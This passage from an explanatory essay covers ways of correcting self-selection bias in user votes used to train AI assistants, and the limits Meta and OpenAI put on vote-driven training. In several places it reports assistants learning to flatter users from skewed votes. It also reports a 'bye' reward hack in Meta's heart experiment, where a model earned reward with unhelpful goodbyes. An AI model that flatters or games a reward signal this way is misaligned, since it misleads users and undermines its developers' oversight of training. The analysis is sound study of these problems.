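A developer can try to correct votes for self-selection before training on them. Statisticians have several methods for this, most of them older than AI assistants. All of them compensate for missing votes by assuming something about the people who didn't vote.

### One vote per user

The simplest correction is to count at most one vote from each user, or to average each user's votes so that all voters have equal weight. This changes nothing in the café example, because the developer showed the pair to each user only once, so nobody could vote twice. Frequent voters were over-represented because they were more likely to vote at all.

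Limiting each user to one vote helps when users have many chances to vote. Suppose each of the 100,000 users sees 100 pairs, each with a flattering and a candid answer, and always prefers the same kind. An occasional voter then has a 63% chance of voting at least once, and a frequent voter is almost certain to. Under the limit, flattery gets 44.5% of the votes, close to the 43% of users who prefer it. If each user sees only ten pairs, flattery gets 52.9% and still wins. The limit therefore works only over a period in which most people vote, which could be very long. At least two thirds of the Google developers in Nam and colleagues' study cast no vote in nine weeks.

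Users who cast the same number of votes can still choose which responses to vote on. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) tested how much it matters who judges which response. They trained models on people's recorded judgments of whether an assistant's responses were safe. Each person contributed the same number of judgments, and each response had a fixed number of judges from each demographic group. The researchers changed only who judged each response, using past judgments to pick people likely to call it unsafe. Although all the judgments were sincere, the trained model then flagged more new responses as unsafe, by 63 percentage points in one of four tests and by 5 to 9 points in the others, where not every increase was statistically clear. Real users don't coordinate like this, so the experiment shows only that such a skew is possible when everyone participates equally.

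### Weighting votes by voting rate

Propensity weighting weights each vote by the inverse of the estimated chance that the user would cast it. A vote from someone who votes 1% of the time therefore stands for 100 users, while a vote from someone who votes 10% of the time stands for 10.

| Group | Votes | Weight | Weighted votes | Weighted votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional voters | 900 | 100 | 90,000 | 36,000 |
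| Frequent voters | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Everyone | 1,900 | – | 100,000 | 43,000 (43%) |

The weights recover the true share, but they make the estimate less precise because 900 votes now carry 90% of the weight. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted votes that would give about the same precision:

$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{100{,}000^2}{900 \times 100^2 + 1{,}000 \times 10^2} \approx 1{,}100.$$

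The margin of error grows from 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points, a small price for removing an error of 12.8 points.

Weighting adds more variance when some voting rates are tiny, because a few votes can then decide the result. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes this variance and the difficulty of setting accurate propensities as the method's main weaknesses. One remedy is clipping, which limits the size of each weight. With a limit of 50, the café votes would show 45.5% for A and have an effective sample size of about 1,290. Clipping is a poor choice here because, with a penalty of 0.1, an assistant trained on the clipped votes would flatter 14% of the time, compared with under 6% for one trained on the true average.

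A developer can calculate voting rates from its logs, but it has to estimate them for groups of similar users rather than use each user's own rate. With individual rates, someone who votes on 2 of 100 responses would get a weight of 50 per vote, and someone who votes on 20 would get a weight of 5. Each would have a total weight of 100, so the result would be the same as averaging each user's votes, and people who haven't voted would still be missing.

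Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied propensity weighting to recommender systems, which predict how people will rate items such as films. In one simulation, people mostly rated films they liked. One set of predictions was off by an average of 0.102 stars and another by 0.026, but the unweighted ratings put these errors at 0.011 and 0.173, making the worse set look better. The weighted estimates matched the true errors. A developer that chooses which model to release by raw approval rate could make the same kind of mistake.

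The simulation used the correct propensities, but Schnabel and colleagues found that estimates only have to be better than assuming that every rating is equally likely to appear. If the café developer believed that occasional voters voted 2% of the time, twice the real rate, the weighted votes would show 45.5% for A, which is still much closer to the truth than 55.8%.

No weight can represent people who never vote, and Schnabel and colleagues assume that every rating has some chance of appearing. Suppose 30,000 of the café's 90,000 occasional voters never vote, and only 20% of them prefer A. The other 60,000 are evenly split and vote 1.5% of the time, so the group's overall preference and voting rate are unchanged. The weighted votes now show 52% for A, even though most users prefer the other answer.

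### Weighting by group or topic

Post-stratification uses the size of each group instead of its voting rate. The developer calculates the preference among each group's voters, then averages these figures, weighted by group size. For the café this gives $0.9 \times 40\% + 0.1 \times 70\% = 43\%$, the same answer as before.

The method assumes that voters in a group have the same preferences as the group's other members, so its success depends on how the developer draws the groups. If the developer divided users by country and every country had the same mix of frequent and occasional voters, 55.8% of the votes in each country would be for A, and the weighted average would also be 55.8%. Age and country are easy to record, but they help only if they are related to both voting and preference.

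A developer can also weight votes by topic. If coding questions make up half of all conversations but receive a tenth of the votes, it can increase the weight of those votes until they count for half. This corrects for differences in voting rates between topics, but not between users within a topic.

### When the reaction decides who votes

All these weights fail if the decision to vote depends on the reaction itself. In the earlier example, measured approval was 44% although 80% of responses satisfied the user, because 5% of dissatisfied users voted and only 1% of satisfied ones did. If all users are alike, they have the same average voting rate, 1.8%, so weighting by user gives every vote the same weight and leaves measured approval at 44%. Weighting by group or topic doesn't help if the voting rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users differ in the same way in each one.

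Weights of 100 for a thumbs-up and 20 for a thumbs-down would recover the true 80%. To calculate these weights, the developer would need to know how many of the users who didn't vote were satisfied, which is what it was trying to find out.

The developer knows only that 0.8% of responses got a thumbs-up and 1.0% got a thumbs-down. It has three unknowns, the satisfaction rate $q$ and the two voting rates $v_+$ and $v_-$, but only two equations:

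$$q\,v_+ = 0.008, \qquad (1-q)\,v_- = 0.010.$$

Many combinations satisfy both:

| Users who are satisfied | Satisfied users who vote | Dissatisfied users who vote |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0% | 1.25% |
| 44% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 95% | 0.84% | 20% |

Any satisfaction rate from 0.8% to 99% fits the votes perfectly. More votes would make the two totals more precise but give no reason to prefer one row over another. Statisticians say the satisfaction rate is not identified. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) similarly asks whether behaviour can reveal users' biases at all, before anyone tries to correct for them.

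### Adding outside knowledge of voting rates

Morandi and Viswanathan, of the technology company Cisco, tested whether a rough idea of the voting rates is enough to solve this problem. They took 20,000 responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that includes GPT-4's scores, and counted the roughly 62.5% that scored at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory. An algorithm sorted the prompts into 18 topics, and the researchers dropped the 49% of responses whose prompts fitted none of them. A company that did this with a real product would learn nothing about its users' more unusual conversations.

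They then simulated the votes. Satisfied users voted 2% to 12% of the time, depending on the topic. Dissatisfied users voted more often, by a factor that also varied by topic, up to a set maximum.

The most successful method was a statistical model. Its rough starting assumptions were that satisfied users vote about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users vote about 2.5 times as often. It included no such assumption about the quality of the responses. The table compares its errors, in percentage points, with those of the plain average and of weighting by topic.

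| Maximum ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied voting | Plain average | Weighting by topic | Model with outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The model's errors ranged from 4 to 13 points. The plain average's errors ranged from 25 to 43 points according to the paper's abstract, but the detailed results also include an error of 2.5 points when satisfied and dissatisfied users vote equally often. In that case, the model with outside knowledge did worse than every alternative because it corrected for a difference that didn't exist.

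When the maximum ratio was 10, the four other statistical models in the comparison, which used no outside information, misestimated quality by 22 to 33 points. Even for the elaborate models, several combinations fitted the votes equally well. One model assumed that the two voting rates were the same in every topic and overestimated quality by 22 points, while the other three underestimated it.

Outside knowledge made the estimate more accurate but not very precise. In the main test, the model estimated quality at 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 37.6% to 72.0%, which was too wide to establish that most responses were satisfactory. In 50 repetitions, its interval always contained the true figure but was typically 40 points wide. The simplest statistical model gave intervals only about 6 points wide, and none of them contained the true figure.

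The simulation also favoured the method, because satisfied users' voting rates were drawn from a range with an average of 7%, exactly what the model assumed. A real developer would have to estimate this figure. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest calculating it from the number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, assuming that half of all responses are satisfactory. If 5% of responses get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, this assumption implies that 10% of satisfied users vote and that dissatisfied users vote twice as often. But if 80% of responses were satisfactory, the same counts would mean that dissatisfied users vote eight times as often as satisfied ones.

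Morandi and Viswanathan reply that the assumption does little harm, because the model's priors are weak and the true figure for any commercial product should lie between 30% and 70%. But the deployed system they cite as motivation received 34% positive feedback and had an estimated quality of 83%.

That estimate comes from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), published to stop others from patenting the method. Morandi and Viswanathan equate its core method with the simplest statistical model in their comparison, which missed by 26 points in the main test. If that method produced the 83%, the figure is weak evidence of the system's true quality, though the raw votes were probably still misleading.

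### Asking a random sample

The most reliable outside knowledge comes from asking randomly chosen users to rate randomly chosen responses. If everyone replied, 400 ratings would measure the 80% satisfaction rate to within 4 points, regardless of who normally votes. The developer could also use them to calculate how often satisfied and dissatisfied users vote. If 80% of users are satisfied and 0.8% of responses get a thumbs-up, then 1% of satisfied users vote. The same calculation gives 5% for dissatisfied users. The developer could then use these rates to weight its much larger collection of ordinary votes.

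Schnabel and colleagues did this with ratings of songs on Yahoo. They had over 300,000 ratings of songs users had chosen themselves, and ratings from 5,400 users who each rated ten songs picked at random. They used 5% of the ratings of random songs, about 2,700, to estimate how a user's opinion of a song affected the chance that they rated it. Weighting the self-selected ratings accordingly reduced the average squared error of their predictions on the remaining ratings of random songs from 1.89 to 0.99.

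In another test, 290 people rated coats from a simulated online shop. The researchers estimated the chance of a rating from characteristics such as the person's age and the coat's colour, without using random ratings. The error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The improvement was larger on the Yahoo data, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to attribute this to the random ratings. The Yahoo result still shows that a small random sample can make a large self-selected one more useful.

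Correcting votes is harder for assistants than for songs, because thousands of people may rate the same song but most responses have a single reader. The developer would therefore have to estimate voting rates for kinds of responses, such as warm and candid ones, with enough random ratings of each. About 1,000 per kind would be enough to detect the difference in the earlier example, where warm answers satisfied 80% of users and candid ones 85%, although the votes favoured warmth.

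Some people will also ignore the request, and whether they reply may depend on their opinion. Suppose 20% of satisfied users reply and 30% of dissatisfied ones do. Measured satisfaction would then be 73%, which is 7 points too low, whereas the ordinary votes were 36 points too low. An imperfect random survey can therefore be much more accurate than voluntary votes. But it interrupts people, and the developer has to repeat it if a new design or a different tone changes how readily they vote.

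### Filtering out careless voters

Cai and Li use their model of users who are attentive only some of the time to filter out careless votes. Their method shows users responses from two different models, one usually better than the other. If the better model wins a share $\mu$ of careful comparisons, a user who pays attention a fraction $\eta$ of the time picks it with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

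A user who picks each model half the time is probably clicking at random. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attention and estimating how attention varies across all users, until the estimates settle. The developer then trains only on votes from the more attentive users.

This method has its own identification problem. If users pick the better model 60% of the time, it might win 60% of careful comparisons with users who always pay attention, or it might win every careful comparison with users who pay attention a fifth of the time and otherwise vote at random. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate $\mu$. That estimate would be rough, with a margin of error of about 12 points for 50 labels and a true win rate of 74%.

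The researchers tested the filter on 400 simulated users who each made 50 comparisons, with a reward model standing in for careful judgement. Keeping the most attentive 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points. When both responses came from the same model, the filter could not identify the attentive users. The win rate stayed at 59%, although filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%.

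The filter could worsen the skew in self-selected votes. It assumes that all careful users share the same overall preferences, so it can't distinguish disagreement from carelessness. If a flattering model wins most comparisons, a careful user who prefers the candid model 30 times out of 50 looks completely inattentive, and removing such users would increase the majority for flattery. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or accounting for their prompts if they ask about different things, but people may also disagree about the same café plan.

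A strict filter would also favour frequent voters, because it takes many votes to show that someone is attentive. Cai and Li describe one version that keeps only users who are at least 95% likely to be attentive. Suppose 80% of users pay attention nearly all the time and the rest do so 20% of the time. If the better model wins 74% of careful comparisons, a typical attentive user would need about 20 votes to pass, but voters on Chatbot Arena cast fewer than three on average.

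Other methods correct for wrong votes without judging individual users. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes training objectives that allow for errors in the recorded preferences. These can help with misclicks but not with missing votes. If the café developer assumed that a tenth of its votes were misclicks and corrected for them, support for A would rise from 55.8% to 57.3%, even further from the true 43%.

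### Correcting the reward model

A developer can use an accurate satisfaction rate to measure how well its assistant is doing, but not to decide which answers to train towards. A reward model has to predict how answers compare, including answers that nobody has rated, so correcting its training is harder than correcting an average.

Developers can apply propensity weighting to this task by multiplying each example's loss by its weight. *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, bases the weights on the chance that a user would give feedback on each response, and also models errors in the feedback. It reports gains of 49.2% and 32.7% on two safety tests. If a developer estimates that chance from the response alone, the weights can correct for some kinds of responses attracting more votes, but not for satisfied and dissatisfied readers of the same response voting at different rates.

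*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, deals with signals that are only ever positive, such as copying a response. Its method, ImplicitRM, assumes that users copy a response when they like it and are also inclined to act. One part of the model predicts from the text how likely the user is to like the response, and another predicts how likely the user is to be inclined to act. Suppose these predictions are 80% and 30% for a response that nobody copied. The chance of no copy is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.3 = 76\%$, and the chance that the user liked the response but did nothing is $0.8 \times 0.7 = 56\%$. ImplicitRM therefore treats the response as $56/76 \approx 74\%$ likely to have pleased the user, whereas Meta's heart classifier would have labelled a response that received no heart as 0.

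The researchers hid some of the ratings in three public datasets to simulate missing feedback, then measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as dislike | 12% | 15% | 55% |
| Standard propensity weighting | 6% | 15% | 59% |
| ImplicitRM | 31% | 52% | 79% |

Standard propensity weighting helped little because it still treated missing feedback as dislike. When the team trained a chat model with each reward model, ImplicitRM also gave the best results on three safety tests. On one, a model's safety score was 0.84 with the simplest reward model and 0.93 with ImplicitRM.

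These tests don't show that ImplicitRM could correct a bias towards warmth, because in the simulation, as the paper describes it, every response that users liked had the same chance of receiving feedback. Real users may be more likely to give feedback on a warm answer they like than on a candid answer they like.

The identification problem also returns here. In the earlier example, 2.4% of warm answers and 0.85% of candid ones got a heart, although users liked candid answers slightly more often. The same percentages would result if users liked 96% of the warm answers and only 34% of the candid ones, and gave hearts to 2.5% of the answers they liked in each group. The reward model should favour candour in the first case and warmth in the second. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the model's estimates of who liked the response and who was inclined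 to act are correct, but hearts alone can't guarantee that they are. A stronger test would train the reward model on real reactions and compare its predictions with ratings from randomly chosen users.

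## How developers limit what votes can decide

Besides correcting votes, developers can limit how much votes affect an assistant. They can restrict which conversations enter the training data, give votes less weight in the reward, or decline to release a model that users liked. Meta has described such measures in research papers, and OpenAI has described them in company posts and system cards, the reports on safety tests that it publishes when it releases a model.

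### Meta's limits on training data and rewards

The table lists the main limits Nie and colleagues used for Meta's social characters, then the separate rewards Han and colleagues used in the heart experiment.

| Limit | Part of the skew it addresses | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the sample to traffic or to set targets, by topic, language and region | Topics or regions that are over-represented by accident | None reported |
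| At most 3% of conversations from any one character | Influence of popular characters | None reported |
| At least 10% opening turns | Extra weight of long conversations | None reported |
| Dropping comparisons with large differences in length or emoji count | Style that wins regardless of substance | None reported separately |
| Reward-model win rate below 65% | Enlargement of a skew during training | Engagement rose again in the next three versions, but without a controlled test |
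| User signals only for ranking candidate training examples | Direct pursuit of votes | No controlled test |
| Separate helpfulness and safety rewards | Loss of quality and safety as votes gain weight | Both still got worse |

Nie and colleagues list no cap per user among their sampling limits. Suppose a tenth of users have ten times as many conversations as everyone else, and so supply 53% of the total. If they chat with the same mix of characters as other people, they will still supply 53% after the developer caps each character at 3%. Nie and colleagues also balance short and long conversations partly for "power user retention", which suggests that they want heavy users to have some influence.

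The minimum for opening turns gives light users slightly more weight. Every conversation has one opening turn, so opening turns represent long and short conversations equally. Suppose half of all conversations last 2 turns and half last 38. The short conversations and the opening turns each make up 5% of all turns. Raising opening turns to 10% of the sample increases the short conversations' share to about 7%. Nie and colleagues set the minimum to improve first impressions, not to correct for heavy use.

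The way developers select prompts can also skew the training data. They often focus reinforcement learning on the prompts where a model's answers score worst. At Meta, long conversations scored lower for reasons unrelated to difficulty, so this method over-represented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold. The team switched to prompts where the scores of several responses varied most.

The style filters are meant to stop a reward model from learning that long or emoji-filled answers are better. The team also checks whether particular phrases appear more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and tracks such habits after each stage of training. The clearest measured effect came from a program that cut overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" from training examples and prompts, after which repetitive phrases in live conversations fell by 60%. But filters like these catch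 flattery only in forms that software can count, so they would miss an answer that endorses, in plain prose, a café plan likely to fail.

After version 12 failed, the team decided that each later version should win less than 65% of the reward model's comparisons with its predecessor, and ideally about 60%, though Nie and colleagues elsewhere give the limit as 70%. A reward model is reliable only for conversations similar to those it was trained on. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 57.5% of the comparisons they made in December by reading finished conversations, but on 51.3% of those they made while chatting, which is barely better than guessing.

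Keeping each step small slows the growth of a skew but doesn't change its direction. If a reward model wrongly favours flattery, every release can still move a little further towards flattery. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if eight successive releases each beat the previous one 60% of the time, the last would beat the starting version 96% of the time, assuming the reward model's preferences stayed the same.

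Using predicted votes only to rank training examples is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the heart experiment that produced the "bye" hack ranked responses too. Han and colleagues generated four responses at a time and trained on the best, over about 10,000 steps. The character team rebuilds its ranked dataset once per version and combines user signals with other scores, so votes have fewer chances to influence training.

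A small influence from user signals can still grow large over repeated rounds of training. Suppose half of a model's responses are flattering, and one of four candidate responses is selected for each prompt. On a fifth of the prompts, the user signal determines the selection, and a flattering response wins whenever there is one. On the rest, the selection doesn't depend on flattery. If the model learns to reproduce the selected responses, it will flatter 59% of the time after one round and 83% after five.

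In the heart experiment, Han and colleagues first used a safety classifier to remove unsafe examples from the heart data, but the heart model still penalised proper refusals almost as much. They then relied on separate helpfulness and safety rewards to limit the heart reward's influence. This only partly worked, since helpfulness and safety still declined. The most practical limit they found was to try several weights for the heart reward and choose a moderate one.

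The success may have been only partial because each reward had its own set of prompts. Answers to prompts in the hearts set were scored only on their predicted chance of getting a heart, so an unhelpful goodbye could get the highest score. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. They expect this to allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not repeated goodbyes in the middle. They left the idea for future work.

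The limits on Meta's characters exist to raise engagement, so a change that made the characters more flattering and kept people chatting could pass every limit in the table.

### What OpenAI changed after April 2025

After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI promised to change how it approves releases. It would let concerns about behaviour block a launch, add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and explain known limitations when it announced an update. In some cases, it would also let users opt in to an "alpha" phase to try a model early.

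Opt-in testing has the same weakness as voting, because the testers select themselves. If café users joined at the same rates as they vote, 55.8% of the testers would prefer the flattering answer, compared with 43% of all users. But alpha testers can explain what bothers them, and a developer learns much more from a complaint that the model praises everything than from a thumbs-down. Their comments could help developers find problems, but the number of testers who liked the model would be a poor basis for releasing it.

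OpenAI has given the most detail about a change in training. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy in conversations resembling real traffic and used the score as a reward. This discourages flattery even when users vote for it. In the café example, training on the skewed votes raised flattery to 91%. If a sycophancy score lowered the flattering answer's total reward by 0.3, the assistant would flatter 34% of the time. A reduction of 0.5 would bring that down to about 6%, close to the result of training on accurate votes. The developer therefore has to choose how much flattery to allow, because the votes no longer determine it.

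On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users.

The A/B figures are especially useful because OpenAI took them from a random sample of responses, so they don't depend on who votes. They still give more weight to heavy users, who receive more responses. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so a 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of responses to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. A model trained to lower a grader's score may learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery the grader detects. If OpenAI used the same grader in its tests, the tests would miss the other kinds.

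The same release also introduced a router that decides whether GPT-5's fast model or its reasoning model should answer. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. People who switch models by hand may not be typical users, so their choices could skew the router's decisions too. This would more likely lead to a poor choice of model than to a more flattering answer.

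In October 2025 OpenAI introduced a test for a narrower and more serious problem, emotional reliance. It checks whether ChatGPT's responses encourage unhealthy dependence or attachment. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on this test than the October version of GPT-5 Instant, but better than the August version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company now also has simulated users hold long conversations with the model and grades every reply, because some problems emerge only after many turns.

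An August 2026 update shows how OpenAI weighs such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives results for deliberately difficult simulated conversations. The new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, for Plus and Pro subscribers, followed the rules on emotional reliance in 96.1% of its replies, compared with 98.9% for the previous ChatGPT model, and OpenAI treated the two as comparable. On self-harm, compliance fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant decline.

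OpenAI released the model anyway and reported that undesirable responses had not become more common in online tests. As in April 2025, the company went ahead despite a warning sign because the live results looked good. This time, however, the live tests measured harmful responses instead of how much users liked the model. That is an improvement, although OpenAI was still investigating why its offline and online results differed.

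Tests of emotional reliance would probably miss the flattering café answer, because praising a weak business plan doesn't necessarily make the user dependent on the assistant. The August 2026 system card has no section on sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether the improvement in GPT-5 has lasted. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy without publishing the results.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model like this before staff use it internally. OpenAI introduced them, along with other precautions, because the model could carry out cyberattacks, not because of concerns about flattery. It is harder to establish whether such concerns have ever stopped a release, because system cards accompany released models and are a poor record of rejected ones.

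### Stated policies on engagement

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to optimising responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Under this wording, OpenAI can still try to increase time in ChatGPT that it considers beneficial. Someone has to judge whether an hour of reassurance is beneficial, because neither votes nor return visits can settle that.

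In August 2025 OpenAI also wrote that since the April update it had changed how it uses feedback, but it didn't explain how. It said it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether users liked an answer in the moment. The same post introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, though OpenAI gave no figures on whether they shorten sessions. The change to feedback is much harder for outsiders to check than the reminders, which anyone can see.

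The company also has a financial interest in frequent use. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record daily and weekly users, and describes a cycle in which better models bring wider adoption and more revenue. This doesn't contradict the commitment, since a company can gain users without keeping each of them longer. But the financial interest gives managers a reason to favour the version that brings people back, even if no reward in training measures return visits. A documented case of OpenAI rejecting such a version because it was more flattering would be better evidence than any policy statement.

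Meta's position on its social characters is easier to assess because the company openly pursues engagement and publishes the results. Models also do not always follow their developers' published specifications, and *SpecEval* (2025) cites OpenAI's April update as an example.

### Asking users later

Someone who votes on café advice right after reading it knows how it felt to read but not yet whether it was any good. A developer could instead ask a month later whether it helped. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should offer at least one opt-in mode designed for long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. They would keep ordinary preference training for tasks such as coding and summarising, where users can judge the result at once.

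In this mode, the developer would ask users days or weeks later whether they regretted a decision or had made progress towards a goal. It could also use established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Anderson and colleagues suggest first using the answers to evaluate models, and training on them only after validating them.

The paper describes several possible training signals. The method that needs the fewest resources scores each reply for things that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging the user to see another person's perspective. A more demanding method trains a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The most demanding compares whole conversations and prefers those that end in less regret or greater clarity. The paper gives the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's mixed signals.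 Each comforting reply may be reasonable by itself, but weeks of them can delay an honest assessment. The paper argues for trying these methods but reports no experiment that tests them.

Asking users to judge a chat later changes what their ratings reflect, but it doesn't make the raters representative. Many people would ignore a question about last month's chat, and those who answered might differ from the rest. People who turned on a well-being mode would also be self-selected. Those who most enjoy flattery might be the least likely to choose an assistant that challenges them, and they would still get flattery in the default mode.

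The delay matters less for choosing between finished models than for training them. Suppose 50% of users of the current version are still glad of its advice a month later, and a more candid version would raise that to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the developer would need about 1,600 replies for each version. If one person in ten replied, it would have to survey about 31,000 people in total, which is easy for a popular assistant, but it would also have to wait a month. Cursor has updated its coding agent as often as every five hours, a rate that would allow more than 140 versions in that time.

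Using the same replies to improve individual answers is much harder. Someone who had 60 exchanges with an assistant that month may not know which of them helped. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem and warn that training tends to drift towards whatever signal is plentiful, usually immediate approval.

Outcomes also depend on luck. If four out of five such cafés fail, one owner in five will still be grateful for the encouragement. An owner who takes the candid advice and never opens won't find out whether the café would have failed, so they may rate the advice lower than it deserves. Later ratings can also miss harm to other people. A user whom the assistant wrongly supported in a quarrel with a friend may be content a month later, while the friend is not. Anderson and colleagues would add constraints on harm to others, but the developer would have to measure that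 harm separately.

Following up on people's personal decisions also raises privacy concerns. Anderson and colleagues answer that developers should collect minimal data, and only from people who consent. They add that engagement targets already affect people's lives without anyone auditing the effects. Requiring consent protects privacy but makes self-selection worse.

Anderson and colleagues also argue against the suggestion that developers could leave training alone and rely on product settings or instructions to the model, because training for approval would keep counteracting them. OpenAI found that system prompts affect a model's responses less than further training does, which gives this argument some support.

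A developer that trains an assistant for users' well-being also has to decide what is good for them. The would-be café owner may understand the odds and want to try anyway. To reduce the risk of paternalism, Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement by citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues accept that default settings and labels would still steer people, and want companies to audit those too.

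Training on votes can impose the preferences of frequent voters on everyone else. Anderson and colleagues want developers to disclose whether they optimise each mode for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes, so that users know what they are choosing.
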